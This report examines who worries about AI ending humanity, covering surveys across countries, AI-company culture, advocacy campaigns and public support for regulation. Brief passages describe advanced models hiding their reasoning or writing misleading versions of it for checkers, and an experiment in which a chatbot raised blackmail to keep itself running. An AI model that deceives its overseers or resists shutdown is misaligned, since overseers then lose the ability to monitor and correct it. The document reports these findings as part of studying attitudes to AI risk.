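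The two studies also asked about different things. In 2021, Gallup described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", which sounds more alarming than a chatbot that writes emails. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) reports that when Gallup tested new questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025, most took AI to mean chatbots. Some of the apparent change in African opinion may therefore come from a change in what people picture when asked about AI.

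More recent surveys do find that people in the West are more worried. A Gallup survey of 37 countries found high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the 37, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A Pew Research Center survey, also of 37 countries, found that concern is especially widespread in high-income ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People there are also more likely than people in middle-income countries to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

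So the West's greater worry isn't just a product of who uses Claude. But these surveys are less informative about the poorest people. Pew compared high-income countries with middle-income ones, and Gallup doesn't ask people how they feel about AI if they have never heard of it. In the typical country Gallup surveyed, about a fifth of adults hadn't. Where half of adults haven't, the results describe only the other half, who are probably richer and more often online.

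How positive people seem about AI also depends on how the survey question is worded. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's finding that a median of 34 percent of adults across 25 countries were mainly concerned about AI and 16 percent were mainly excited. Gallup's results look much more positive, partly because Gallup lets people report several feelings at once. One man in its South African test was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, and also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". He could not have reported both feelings if he had been made to choose between hope and worry.

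### China and the United States

Opinion of AI in China has stayed positive since 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists China with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the most optimistic countries. People in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters, and in 2021 Gallup could not ask them about discrimination. But AI is a less sensitive subject, and people in Japan and South Korea, who can speak more freely, were even more optimistic that year. In Japan, 62 percent expected AI to mostly help, and in South Korea 70 percent did.

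Japan, South Korea and Singapore are rich, so poverty can't be the general explanation for optimism. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people in countries that lead in a technology expect to share in the profits, but the United States leads in AI and its people are among the gloomiest. The foundation thinks religion may be part of the reason. In 2021, 58 percent of Americans said religion was an important part of their daily lives, compared with 17 percent of people in Eastern Asia. Among these religious Americans, 25 percent thought AI would mostly help, compared with 43 percent of other Americans. If only 17 percent of Americans were religious and nothing else changed, the share expecting AI to mostly help would be:

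0.17 × 25 + 0.83 × 43 ≈ 40 percent

The actual figure was 32 percent, compared with 57 percent in Eastern Asia. Religion could therefore account for about a third of the gap, but only if it causes the difference between religious and other Americans.

### Which explanation fits best?

The idea that AI is an opportunity has the most direct support. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and found a strong correlation between a country's excitement about AI and the belief that AI will improve the national economy. Seeing AI as an opportunity would also explain optimism in rich Asian countries. Still, people who like AI for other reasons may assume that it will be good for the economy, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

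The evidence on how using AI affects people's views of it is mixed. In most of Gallup's 37 countries, people who used AI more felt better about it. But Americans have become less happy about AI as they have become more familiar with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that 70 percent call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024, and that the share who believe it does more harm than good has also risen. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The best test will come as AI spreads in poorer countries, where optimism should fade if it depends on people having little contact with AI.

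Some people probably volunteer few worries about AI because they have more urgent problems, but hardship can also make people more fearful. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that where stress is already high, it may affect how people feel about AI. That could help explain the negative feelings in Egypt and Palestine.

We can learn little from any of this about people's fear of extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. More than a quarter of the studies covered the United States and about a twelfth covered China. People outside the United States do take AI seriously. In a 15-country poll described in *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson), just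 over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. But they could have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or anything else. A pollster could fill the gap by asking people in Kenya, China and Germany YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

### Workers whose jobs AI can do

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews to compare people's fears with how AI is used in their occupations. It measures an occupation's exposure to AI as the percentage of its tasks for which people use Claude. Software engineering scores higher than primary-school teaching, for example, because people use Claude heavily for code.

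For every 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure, the share of people who said AI was already replacing them, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. An occupation with 60 percent exposure should therefore have about 6.5 more worried people in every 100 than one with 10 percent. That difference is large relative to how few people voiced this fear at all. People in the most exposed quarter voiced it three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. People early in their careers were also much more worried than senior ones.

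These workers' fears seem to follow what AI can do. However, Claude had to guess people's occupations from passing remarks and could infer a career stage for only about half of the people. Software engineers may also be more afraid because they hear more about AI at work and in the news, regardless of how it affects their own tasks.

Workers' exposure to AI may also affect their views on extinction risk. A programmer who watches AI finish in ten minutes what took her a day last year may expect very powerful AI sooner, though not necessarily a deadly one. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often programmers and teachers raised existential risk in these interviews.

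### Why are daily users calmer and graduates more worried?

Unlike the interviews, Anthropic's Public Record survey of Americans included people who never use AI. Among respondents who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about it causing job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't use it at all. But people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than people with a high school education or less.

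These findings can both be true even though graduates are more likely to use AI at work. An invented example shows how, using 100 graduates and 100 people who left education after high school, and leaving out occasional users.

| Number worried about job losses | Daily users at work | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 22 of 40 | 49 of 60 | 71 of 100 |
| High school only | 5 of 10 | 56 of 90 | 61 of 100 |
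| Both groups | 27 of 50 (54 percent) | 105 of 150 (70 percent) | |

Daily AI users are less worried than non-users among both graduates and non-graduates, and graduates are more worried than non-graduates whether or not they use AI. Graduates are more worried overall because most of them still don't use AI daily, and those who don't use it at all are the most worried group.

The heaviest users, who used AI every day both at work and at home, were less worried about every one of the 20 harms in the survey, including AI "going rogue". Using AI may have reduced their worry, if they discovered its limits or learned to work with it. But people who fear AI may also refuse to use it, or a third factor could lead people both to use AI and to worry less. The heaviest users were disproportionately young, male and urban, and nearly two-thirds of them said they took up new technology early, compared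 with 30 percent of the public. Since using a chatbot to write reports teaches people little about terrorism or surveillance, the gap in worry looks more like a difference in outlook than a result of experience.

Losing a job can also turn a daily user of AI into a non-user. If a company replaces a translator who used AI every day, she no longer uses it at work, so a pollster may count her as a very worried non-user. The remaining daily users are the people who kept their jobs.

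The result for education has similar problems. Anthropic attributes it to graduates' jobs being more exposed to AI, but graduates may also read more about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who worry about job losses also don't necessarily fear for their own jobs. In the same poll, only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete.

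Even among users, people who benefit more from AI don't always fear it less. In the Claude interviews, people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about their jobs than people whose work it had sped up a little. People whose work had slowed down were also worried, including some artists and writers who found AI useless for their own work but expected to lose customers to it. Some of the people most afraid of extinction work at AI companies and presumably use AI more than almost anyone.

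An employer could test how using AI changes people's fears by giving an AI system to a randomly chosen half of its staff and asking everyone about job losses and human extinction six months later. Because of the random choice, the two halves should start with similar views, so a difference in their later answers would be an effect of using AI. The employer would also have to survey people who had left, or the results would leave out workers replaced by AI, such as translators.

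### A data centre next door

Many people's first physical contact with the AI industry is a building. In March 2026, 65 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac pollsters that they opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 24 percent supported one. The poll offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. So nearly half of all adults opposed a local data centre at least partly because of electricity:

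0.65 × 0.72 ≈ 0.47

Supporters most often mentioned jobs. Neither list of reasons included extinction, so the poll can't show whether any opponents were also trying to stop a dangerous technology.

A data centre is almost no evidence about whether AI could end humanity, because a company would build it and use the same amount of electricity whether its future models were safe or deadly. The company's behaviour may be slightly better evidence. If it promises residents that their electricity bills won't rise, and the bills do rise, residents have some reason to doubt its promises about safety. This could raise their estimate of the risk a little, but it should lower their opinion of the company much more.

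Anger about a data centre's substation could make people more afraid of extinction, since they don't always keep the two concerns apart. National trends can't show whether it does. Americans' concern about extinction rose between late 2024 and April 2026, while companies were building data centres across the country, but AI systems also became far more capable in those months.

A better test would use pairs of similar towns that a company had shortlisted for a data centre. A pollster would ask residents about extinction before the company chose and again a year later, then compare the change in the chosen towns with the change in the others. The extinction question would have to come before any mention of data centres, so that anger about bills didn't affect the answers. Even a simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each set of towns to have a good chance of detecting a five-point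 difference, so the pollster would need many pairs. If the data centres affected only people's views of the industry, trust in AI companies would fall in the chosen towns, while fear of extinction would change equally in both sets.

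## How do the communities around AI companies shape what their members believe?

The communities around AI companies push some members toward worrying about extinction and others away from it. A safety researcher in Berkeley may hear arguments for worrying both at work and among friends, while a start-up founder nearby may lose standing for repeating them. It is hard to tell how much of what members believe comes from the people around them, because some people arrive with their minds made up, and staff at the leading companies see test results that outsiders don't.

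### Are people who work in technology more worried?

On average, people who have worked in technology are about as worried as everyone else. In its February and March 2026 survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race.

| | Concerned | Not concerned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have ever worked in technology | 43 percent | 51 percent | 6 percent |
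| All Americans | 41 percent | 45 percent | 14 percent |

Technology workers appear slightly more worried than Americans overall, but only because fewer of them were undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, 46 percent of technology workers were concerned, compared with 48 percent of all Americans. Both differences are too small to mean much. Even if 400 of the 2,177 respondents had worked in technology, the margin of error for that group would be about five points. The group is also very broad, since it includes both someone who sold software in 1998 and someone who trains models at OpenAI.

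Technology workers were more likely to expect that a technology will eventually become more intelligent than people (54 percent versus 46 percent), but this evidently didn't make them more afraid of extinction.

AI experts were less worried than the public when Pew surveyed both groups in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The figures on major harm come from Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*.

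| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20 percent | 35 percent |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 46 percent | 18 percent |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 percent | 11 percent |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25 percent | 56 percent |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 percent | 66 percent |
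| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 percent | 55 percent |

The experts did worry as much as the public about bias and false information. "Major harm" could also mean something far smaller than extinction. The results represent only the experts who replied, and they did so well before the alarming events of summer 2026.

Men are more optimistic about AI than women, and they outnumbered women among the experts, but this explains little of the gap between the experts and the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the United States. The overall figure was 56 percent, so roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent, still far above the public's 17 percent.

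### Who goes into AI work, and who leaves

AI attracts people who are excited by it and people who are frightened of it, and the two groups tend to end up in different jobs. Suppose that, of 1,000 computer science graduates, 100 put the chance of extinction at 30 percent and 900 put it at 1 percent. Some join safety teams and others join product teams.

| | Worried graduates | Unworried graduates | Average estimate |
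|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 3.9 percent |
| Safety teams | 20 | 9 | 21 percent |
| Product teams | 10 | 180 | 2.5 percent |

The safety teams' average in this example is eight times the product teams', even though nobody has changed their mind. Selection therefore raises average concern in some groups and lowers it in others. A visitor to the safety teams might wrongly think that colleagues had persuaded one another to worry.

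Resignations further sort AI companies' staff by how worried they are. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, the remaining staff's average level of worry presumably fell a little, unless his departure made them more worried.

### The arguments people hear most

Arguments go through a similar selection. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070, though he himself put the chance at around 10 percent. He pointed out that a small, clever community had spent years developing the case for worry, and that no community had put the same effort into the case against.

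People who think it's nonsense that AI could end humanity usually work on something else rather than spend five years writing the best possible rebuttal. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics, in which full-time defenders of the faith can feel that they have answered every objection because so few people object full-time. The forecaster added that this imbalance doesn't make a view wrong, because defenders of evolution have a similar advantage over creationists.

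The longest reply to the essay argued that critics had probably spent more total time on the subject, but in less depth and on the kind of argument that wins a chat at the office. It also said that the field was old enough for the main objections to have come up, and that missing the thousandth argument matters much less than missing the tenth. This is a good answer for general arguments about intelligence and goals, which people have discussed for decades, but it is weaker for claims about how particular new systems behave, because people have had less time to object to them.

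In safety circles, repeated exposure mostly increases concern. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The community has strong roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the 2024 paper's other findings, including close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The danger is that everybody makes the same mistake and nobody is in a position to notice it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual community outside universities, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some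 of its strengths.

People who work in AI also discuss its dangers outside work. In *The doom scale*, Nicole Levin, an executive at a San Francisco AI start-up, describes a party where a researcher asked for her P(doom) as if asking about her weekend plans. She said maybe 20 percent, because she is an optimist by nature.

People in AI can also lose touch with how everyone else lives. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that nearly 80 percent of experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day. Only 27 percent of the public said the same. The experts may be partly right, because people don't always notice when they are using AI. But Wiblin admitted that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI were "completely out of touch" with public feeling.

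Hearing the arguments repeatedly doesn't always change people's minds. The hand-picked sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration argued for weeks and hardly changed their estimates of the risk. They took part without moving to Berkeley, and Sempere noticed that people who do move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates. He took this as a sign of social pressure. He had helped at a summer camp on rationality, and came to think that taking people out of their normal lives makes them more open to strange ideas, true or false.

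The long reply argued instead that in most places people are under pressure to laugh at the idea of extinction from AI, because it sounds like science fiction. A person may need friends who take the idea seriously before they can weigh it properly. Both accounts predict that people will become more worried after they move to the Bay Area. They differ about what happens when people move away, which nobody seems to have checked. If social pressure raised people's estimates of the risk, those estimates should drift back down, but if people had simply had their first chance to think about it, the estimates should stay up.

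### Borrowing a colleague's estimate

Nobody can examine every argument about AI, so people adopt conclusions from colleagues they respect. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two forums popular with the AI safety community. When asked whose views they relied on most about when AI would reach certain abilities, respondents most often named themselves.

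That is probably too flattering, because anyone could take part and people with views of their own had more reason to. One commenter on the results wrote that dates given by two well-known researchers had shaped their opinion even when it felt like their own.

Deference becomes dangerous when people count one opinion several times. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks a senior researcher's warning is three times more probable if the danger is real. The warning raises her odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. Nine colleagues then repeat the warning because they trust the same researcher. If she treats all ten as independent, her odds become:

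3¹⁰ ÷ 19 ≈ 3,108 to 1

She is now more than 99.9 percent sure, based on one person's opinion. Few people would do this calculation, but it is easy to treat the worries of ten colleagues as separate evidence.

Deference can make people more or less worried that AI could end humanity, depending on whom they respect. At Anthropic, where the head of alignment research puts the risk above 10 percent, deference probably increases concern. A newcomer at a company whose founder laughs at the idea would learn to dismiss it.

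Some people borrow an estimate and then lower it. One person who replied to Sempere found the worried experts' arguments persuasive but ended up near 5 percent, partly because of doubts like Sempere's. They noted that experts who expect others to lower their estimates have a reason to give higher ones. Another commenter suspected that many people say 5 percent when they mean only that they can't rule out AI ending humanity, since hardly anyone says 0.1 percent. Some people outside that community do go that low, such as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.

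### Who looks foolish

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, studies the AI industry by going to its parties and conferences and interviewing its researchers off the record. In her essay on the city's slang, *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, she writes that a "doomer" is "the lowest-status thing a person can be". She thinks Silicon Valley's rival tribes all believe that technology drives progress, that brilliant individuals need freedom from control, and that markets work better than anything else. A doomer who wants officials to slow AI down goes against all three beliefs.

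Sun narrowed the claim when Qureshi (2026) interviewed her for *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. She said the insult comes mainly from investors and start-up founders, who make up much more of the technology industry than the AI companies do. Many people inside the AI companies are worried themselves, and technical safety research is prestigious there, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the danger. Sun told 80,000 Hours that journalists and policy people also mock those who believe in existential risk.

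The desire for status pushes investors, journalists and officials towards less concern about AI, but it may push safety researchers towards more. Sempere suspected that leaders of the Bay Area community treated high estimates of the risk as the rational view, which would give an ambitious newcomer a reason to find those estimates convincing.

Status may affect what people say more than what they think. Sun worries mainly that a talented 22-year-old who doesn't want to look timid may choose a start-up that promises to automate all human labour over a job in AI safety. She bases this on many conversations but doesn't count how many people chose this way. A researcher could measure part of the effect by asking founders how likely AI is to end humanity, with half answering anonymously and half in front of their investors. If the second group gave lower estimates, concern for reputation would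 be the most likely reason.

### Who gets paid

Sun also describes a half-joking fear of a "permanent underclass", made up of everyone who doesn't own part of an AI company when machines take over most work. A friend of hers doing a doctorate at Berkeley said that about half her cohort had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI companies. Few of them could comfortably believe that their new employer was about to kill everyone, so one would expect the money to make them less concerned about the risk.

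But money may change what people do about a belief without changing the belief itself. Sun says it isn't uncommon for researchers at the leading companies to think there is about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everybody. They keep building it because they hope for cures and abundance, or because they think a rival would build it anyway and they might as well have a stake. At Levin's party, the researcher who asked the question reportedly put his own P(doom) at around 60 percent, and he had bought a Tesla that week.

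Pew's figures fit a modest effect. Among the experts, 63 percent at private companies and 55 percent at universities expected AI to be good for the country. The gap was wider on whether American companies would develop AI responsibly. Sixty percent of university experts had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39 percent of company experts. Pay could explain that gap, but so could selection, since people who distrust companies are less likely to join one. Company staff may also know of precautions that academics don't.

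Safety researchers also depend on funders. A researcher at a non-profit supported by donors who worry about AI would put her own job at risk by concluding that AI posed no real threat of extinction, so she has a financial incentive to be more concerned.

### What staff can see and outsiders can't

Insiders may simply have better information, and none of these pressures rules that out. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of these employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

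The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

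Two dozen sources are too few to show what share of thousands of employees agree, and the most worried people have the most reason to call a reporter. A model can also be too dangerous to release even if it isn't likely to cause extinction, for instance because criminals could use it to break into banks. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

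Timing helps to separate information from social influence. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had a median estimate of 25 percent in spring 2023, and Sempere was arguing against an estimate of 80 percent that same year. The behaviour of models built in 2026 can't explain those figures. More recently, Mills reports that employees "no longer" think release is safe. Who chooses to join a company can't explain why people already working there changed their minds. New evidence could explain it, but so could the mood after Coxon's resignation, when worried colleagues may have found it easier to speak up.

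A company could learn more by asking its staff for anonymous estimates and comparing people who see the internal test results with people who don't. The averages below are invented.

| | Sees the test results | Doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Most friends work in AI safety | 22 percent | 18 percent |
| Few friends work in AI safety | 10 percent | 6 percent |

Here, seeing the results is associated with an estimate 4 points higher, and having friends in AI safety with one 12 points higher. That would suggest that social circle matters more, but people who were already worried may have chosen worried friends. To check for this, the company would have to survey people before they started work and again a year later.

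A quicker check is to show the same test results to outside experts who have different friends and no shares in the company. If they become as alarmed as the staff, the results are probably alarming. If they don't, either the staff have influenced one another or the outsiders have missed something that takes months of daily work to see. Until somebody does this with the newest models, the staff's warnings deserve more weight when they are about what the models did in tests, which the staff saw, than about whether humanity will survive, which they have to infer.

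### Taking the message to YouTube

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions. Some of the groups they helped create now try to reach the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced online creators, including one who used to make videos about novels. While enrolled, they had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe.

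Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded a research group called Palisade. At a closing event, he warned the creators that outsiders don't understand the community's jargon. He tells strangers he meets in bars and airports, "I think we might all die".

Other groups pay for videos directly. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

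Seeking views can also change how creators present AI risk. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but he promoted it because it was frightening, and creators who learn from view counts will keep making that choice.

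David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. But in Pew's surveys, general concern about AI had already reached its 2026 level in 2023, before these video campaigns began. The campaigns could have increased fear of extinction in particular, but so could AI's progress. Sacks isn't neutral either. He has launched his own political fund, and other funds with money from Meta and OpenAI also campaign against "doomers".

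Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed doomers' rhetoric after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. An online account in the suspect's name had discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That suggests an interest in the book's argument, but it can't show what led to the attack. Nor does one person's reaction to the book's warning affect whether the warning is true.

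Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit for AI fairness and accountability, complains that money on both sides has polarised the field while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. He thinks many safety advocates are too friendly with the AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

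View counts also don't measure how many people a video persuaded. A video sponsored by ControlAI on Hank Green's science channel had 1.8 million views, but the campaign hadn't persuaded Green, who presented it. He said afterwards that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

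## What controls on AI do people want, and why do they differ?

Most people want rules for AI, and when forced to choose, more want those rules to protect people than to promote innovation. Majorities of Americans also want AI companies to slow down. People agree less about who should write the rules. Pollsters have rarely told them about the possible downsides of strict rules.

### Choosing between rules in seven countries

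Nearly everyone will say yes if a pollster asks whether AI should be safe. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead made people choose between safety and something else. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint survey experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between packages with randomly varied features, which lets researchers work out how much each feature matters.

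Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, with three features. Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. A respondent might see this pair:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
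| Who develops the rules | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Level | International | National |

Suppose a nurse in Leeds picks Proposal 1. She may care about safety, trust companies more than ministers, or like international rules, and one choice can't show which. But a computer draws the features at random, so safety proposals come with rules set by companies about as often as innovation proposals do. Over thousands of pairs the other features balance out, so if people choose safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

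Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. They chose about 56 percent of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44 percent of those that aimed at innovation, an effect of 12.5 points before rounding. They favored government rules over company rules by only 2.9 points, and international rules over national ones by the same margin.

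The 12.5 points understate how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so safety could neither win nor lose. In the other 57 percent, the gap was:

12.5 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 22 points

When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety by about 61 to 39. By the same calculation, they chose government over companies by only about 52.5 to 47.5.

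The most popular combination was safety, government and international rules, which Lundgren and Tallberg compare to the European Union's AI Act. The least popular was innovation, company and national rules, which they compare to the American approach. Their model predicts that people would choose the first about 59 percent of the time and the second about 41 percent.

People also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). On average, the least popular combination would score about 4.5 and the most popular about 4.8. Both scores are above the midpoint of 4, so people mildly supported almost any regulation. The scores are also close together, so people felt less strongly about the design of the regulation than their choices alone suggest.

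The preference for government rules is less secure than the preference for safety. The three topics came in random order, and people favoured government by 4.0 points more on the second topic than on the first, and by 2.9 points more on the third. Since the average effect was 2.9 points, the effect on the first topic was only about:

2.9 − (0 + 4.0 + 2.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6 points

People had almost no preference for government until they had answered a few questions. They may have thought harder as they went on, or got into a habit. The preference for safety was about the same on all three topics.

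The wording may have increased support for safety, though. "People's safety" makes clear who benefits, while "technological innovation in AI" could sound like a benefit for engineers. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to prevent this by introducing each topic with both the benefits and the risks of AI. Still, "faster medical research" might have drawn more support against safety than "innovation" did.

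Careless answers are a smaller worry. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but those who passed had slightly stronger preferences than the whole sample.

### Where countries differ

The table gives each feature's effect in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks effects small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
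|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

China's preference for safety isn't statistically significant, because its margin of error is about 1.4 points. Its size matters more, since even the top of the range is under 3 points, far below the American figure. India's margin is wider, at about 3.2 points. Few Indians with little schooling join online survey panels, so the pollster gave some of those who did up to 17 times the weight of an average respondent. Without weights, the preferences for safety in China and India are both statistically significant.

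On average, Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI "requires regulation", but they had little preference between rules that protected people and rules that promoted the technology. They were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, which fits the greater optimism about AI outside the West. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth.

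China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries where respondents didn't prefer international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. People in a country that is ahead may not want to share control with its rivals. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting companies regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because people look to others when their state is less able to govern a complex technology.

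These explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them. In China, people may also hesitate to tell a pollster that companies should make rules instead of the government. That could account for some of China's 10.5-point preference for government, the largest of the seven.

### Who wants safety most?

People had a stronger preference for safety if they saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Those who wanted their country to cooperate with others, even if it lost some sovereignty, preferred international rules, while those who didn't had almost no preference about the level at which rules were made.

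People on the left and right hardly differed on any of the three choices. Lundgren and Tallberg placed respondents on the left-right scale by asking about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone, so economic views apparently have little bearing on which AI rules people want.

Perceived risk only weakly predicted whether people wanted AI regulated at all. The simple correlation between the two was 0.11, so risk alone explained about 1 percent of the variation in support. People can see AI as an opportunity and still want rules for it. After adjusting for other traits, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. The gaps between people with high and low education (0.66 points) and between people with high and low incomes (0.62 points) were about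 as large.

Elite respondents, whom Lundgren and Tallberg defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, cared less about safety than people with none of those advantages. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among elite respondents, and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger.

Some of that gap may be a difference between countries. People with high incomes made up 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese one, but about 13 percent in Britain, Germany and the United States. So the elite group probably contained many Indians and Chinese, who cared least about safety whatever their social position. Comparing elites with other people within each country would show whether this explains part of the gap.

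The links with perceived risk have a similar weakness, because the people who saw AI as an opportunity probably included many Chinese respondents. The researchers also assigned the features of the proposals at random, but not people's fears, so the experiment can show that aiming at safety made a proposal more popular but not that fear made people want safety.

### Slow down, pause or stop?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but far fewer want it to stop. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered people four positions in September 2026, 47 percent chose to slow down, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. That month, CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

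Other polls suggest more support for a pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the 2023 letter calling for one, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That is more than twice Quinnipiac's 30 percent, although "proven" is a stricter condition than Quinnipiac's "can be evaluated" and the Institute's survey came before the alarming summer of 2026.

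The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac also offered a milder choice. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless might say yes if a pollster asks only whether they support a pause, because a no would sound like approval of the companies. If "slow down" is also an option, they might choose it because it is closer to what they want. About half of the people who say yes to a pause might be like this.

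AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports answers to an even milder question, asked in late September. Sixty-four percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. In a Fox News poll about the use of AI, 6 in 10 registered voters said it was moving too quickly.

The wish to slow AI down dates back to at least 2023. A memo by Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, lists an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred slowing development, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that development needs to slow down. The questions were worded differently, so the figures don't show that support fell, but they give no sign that it rose either.

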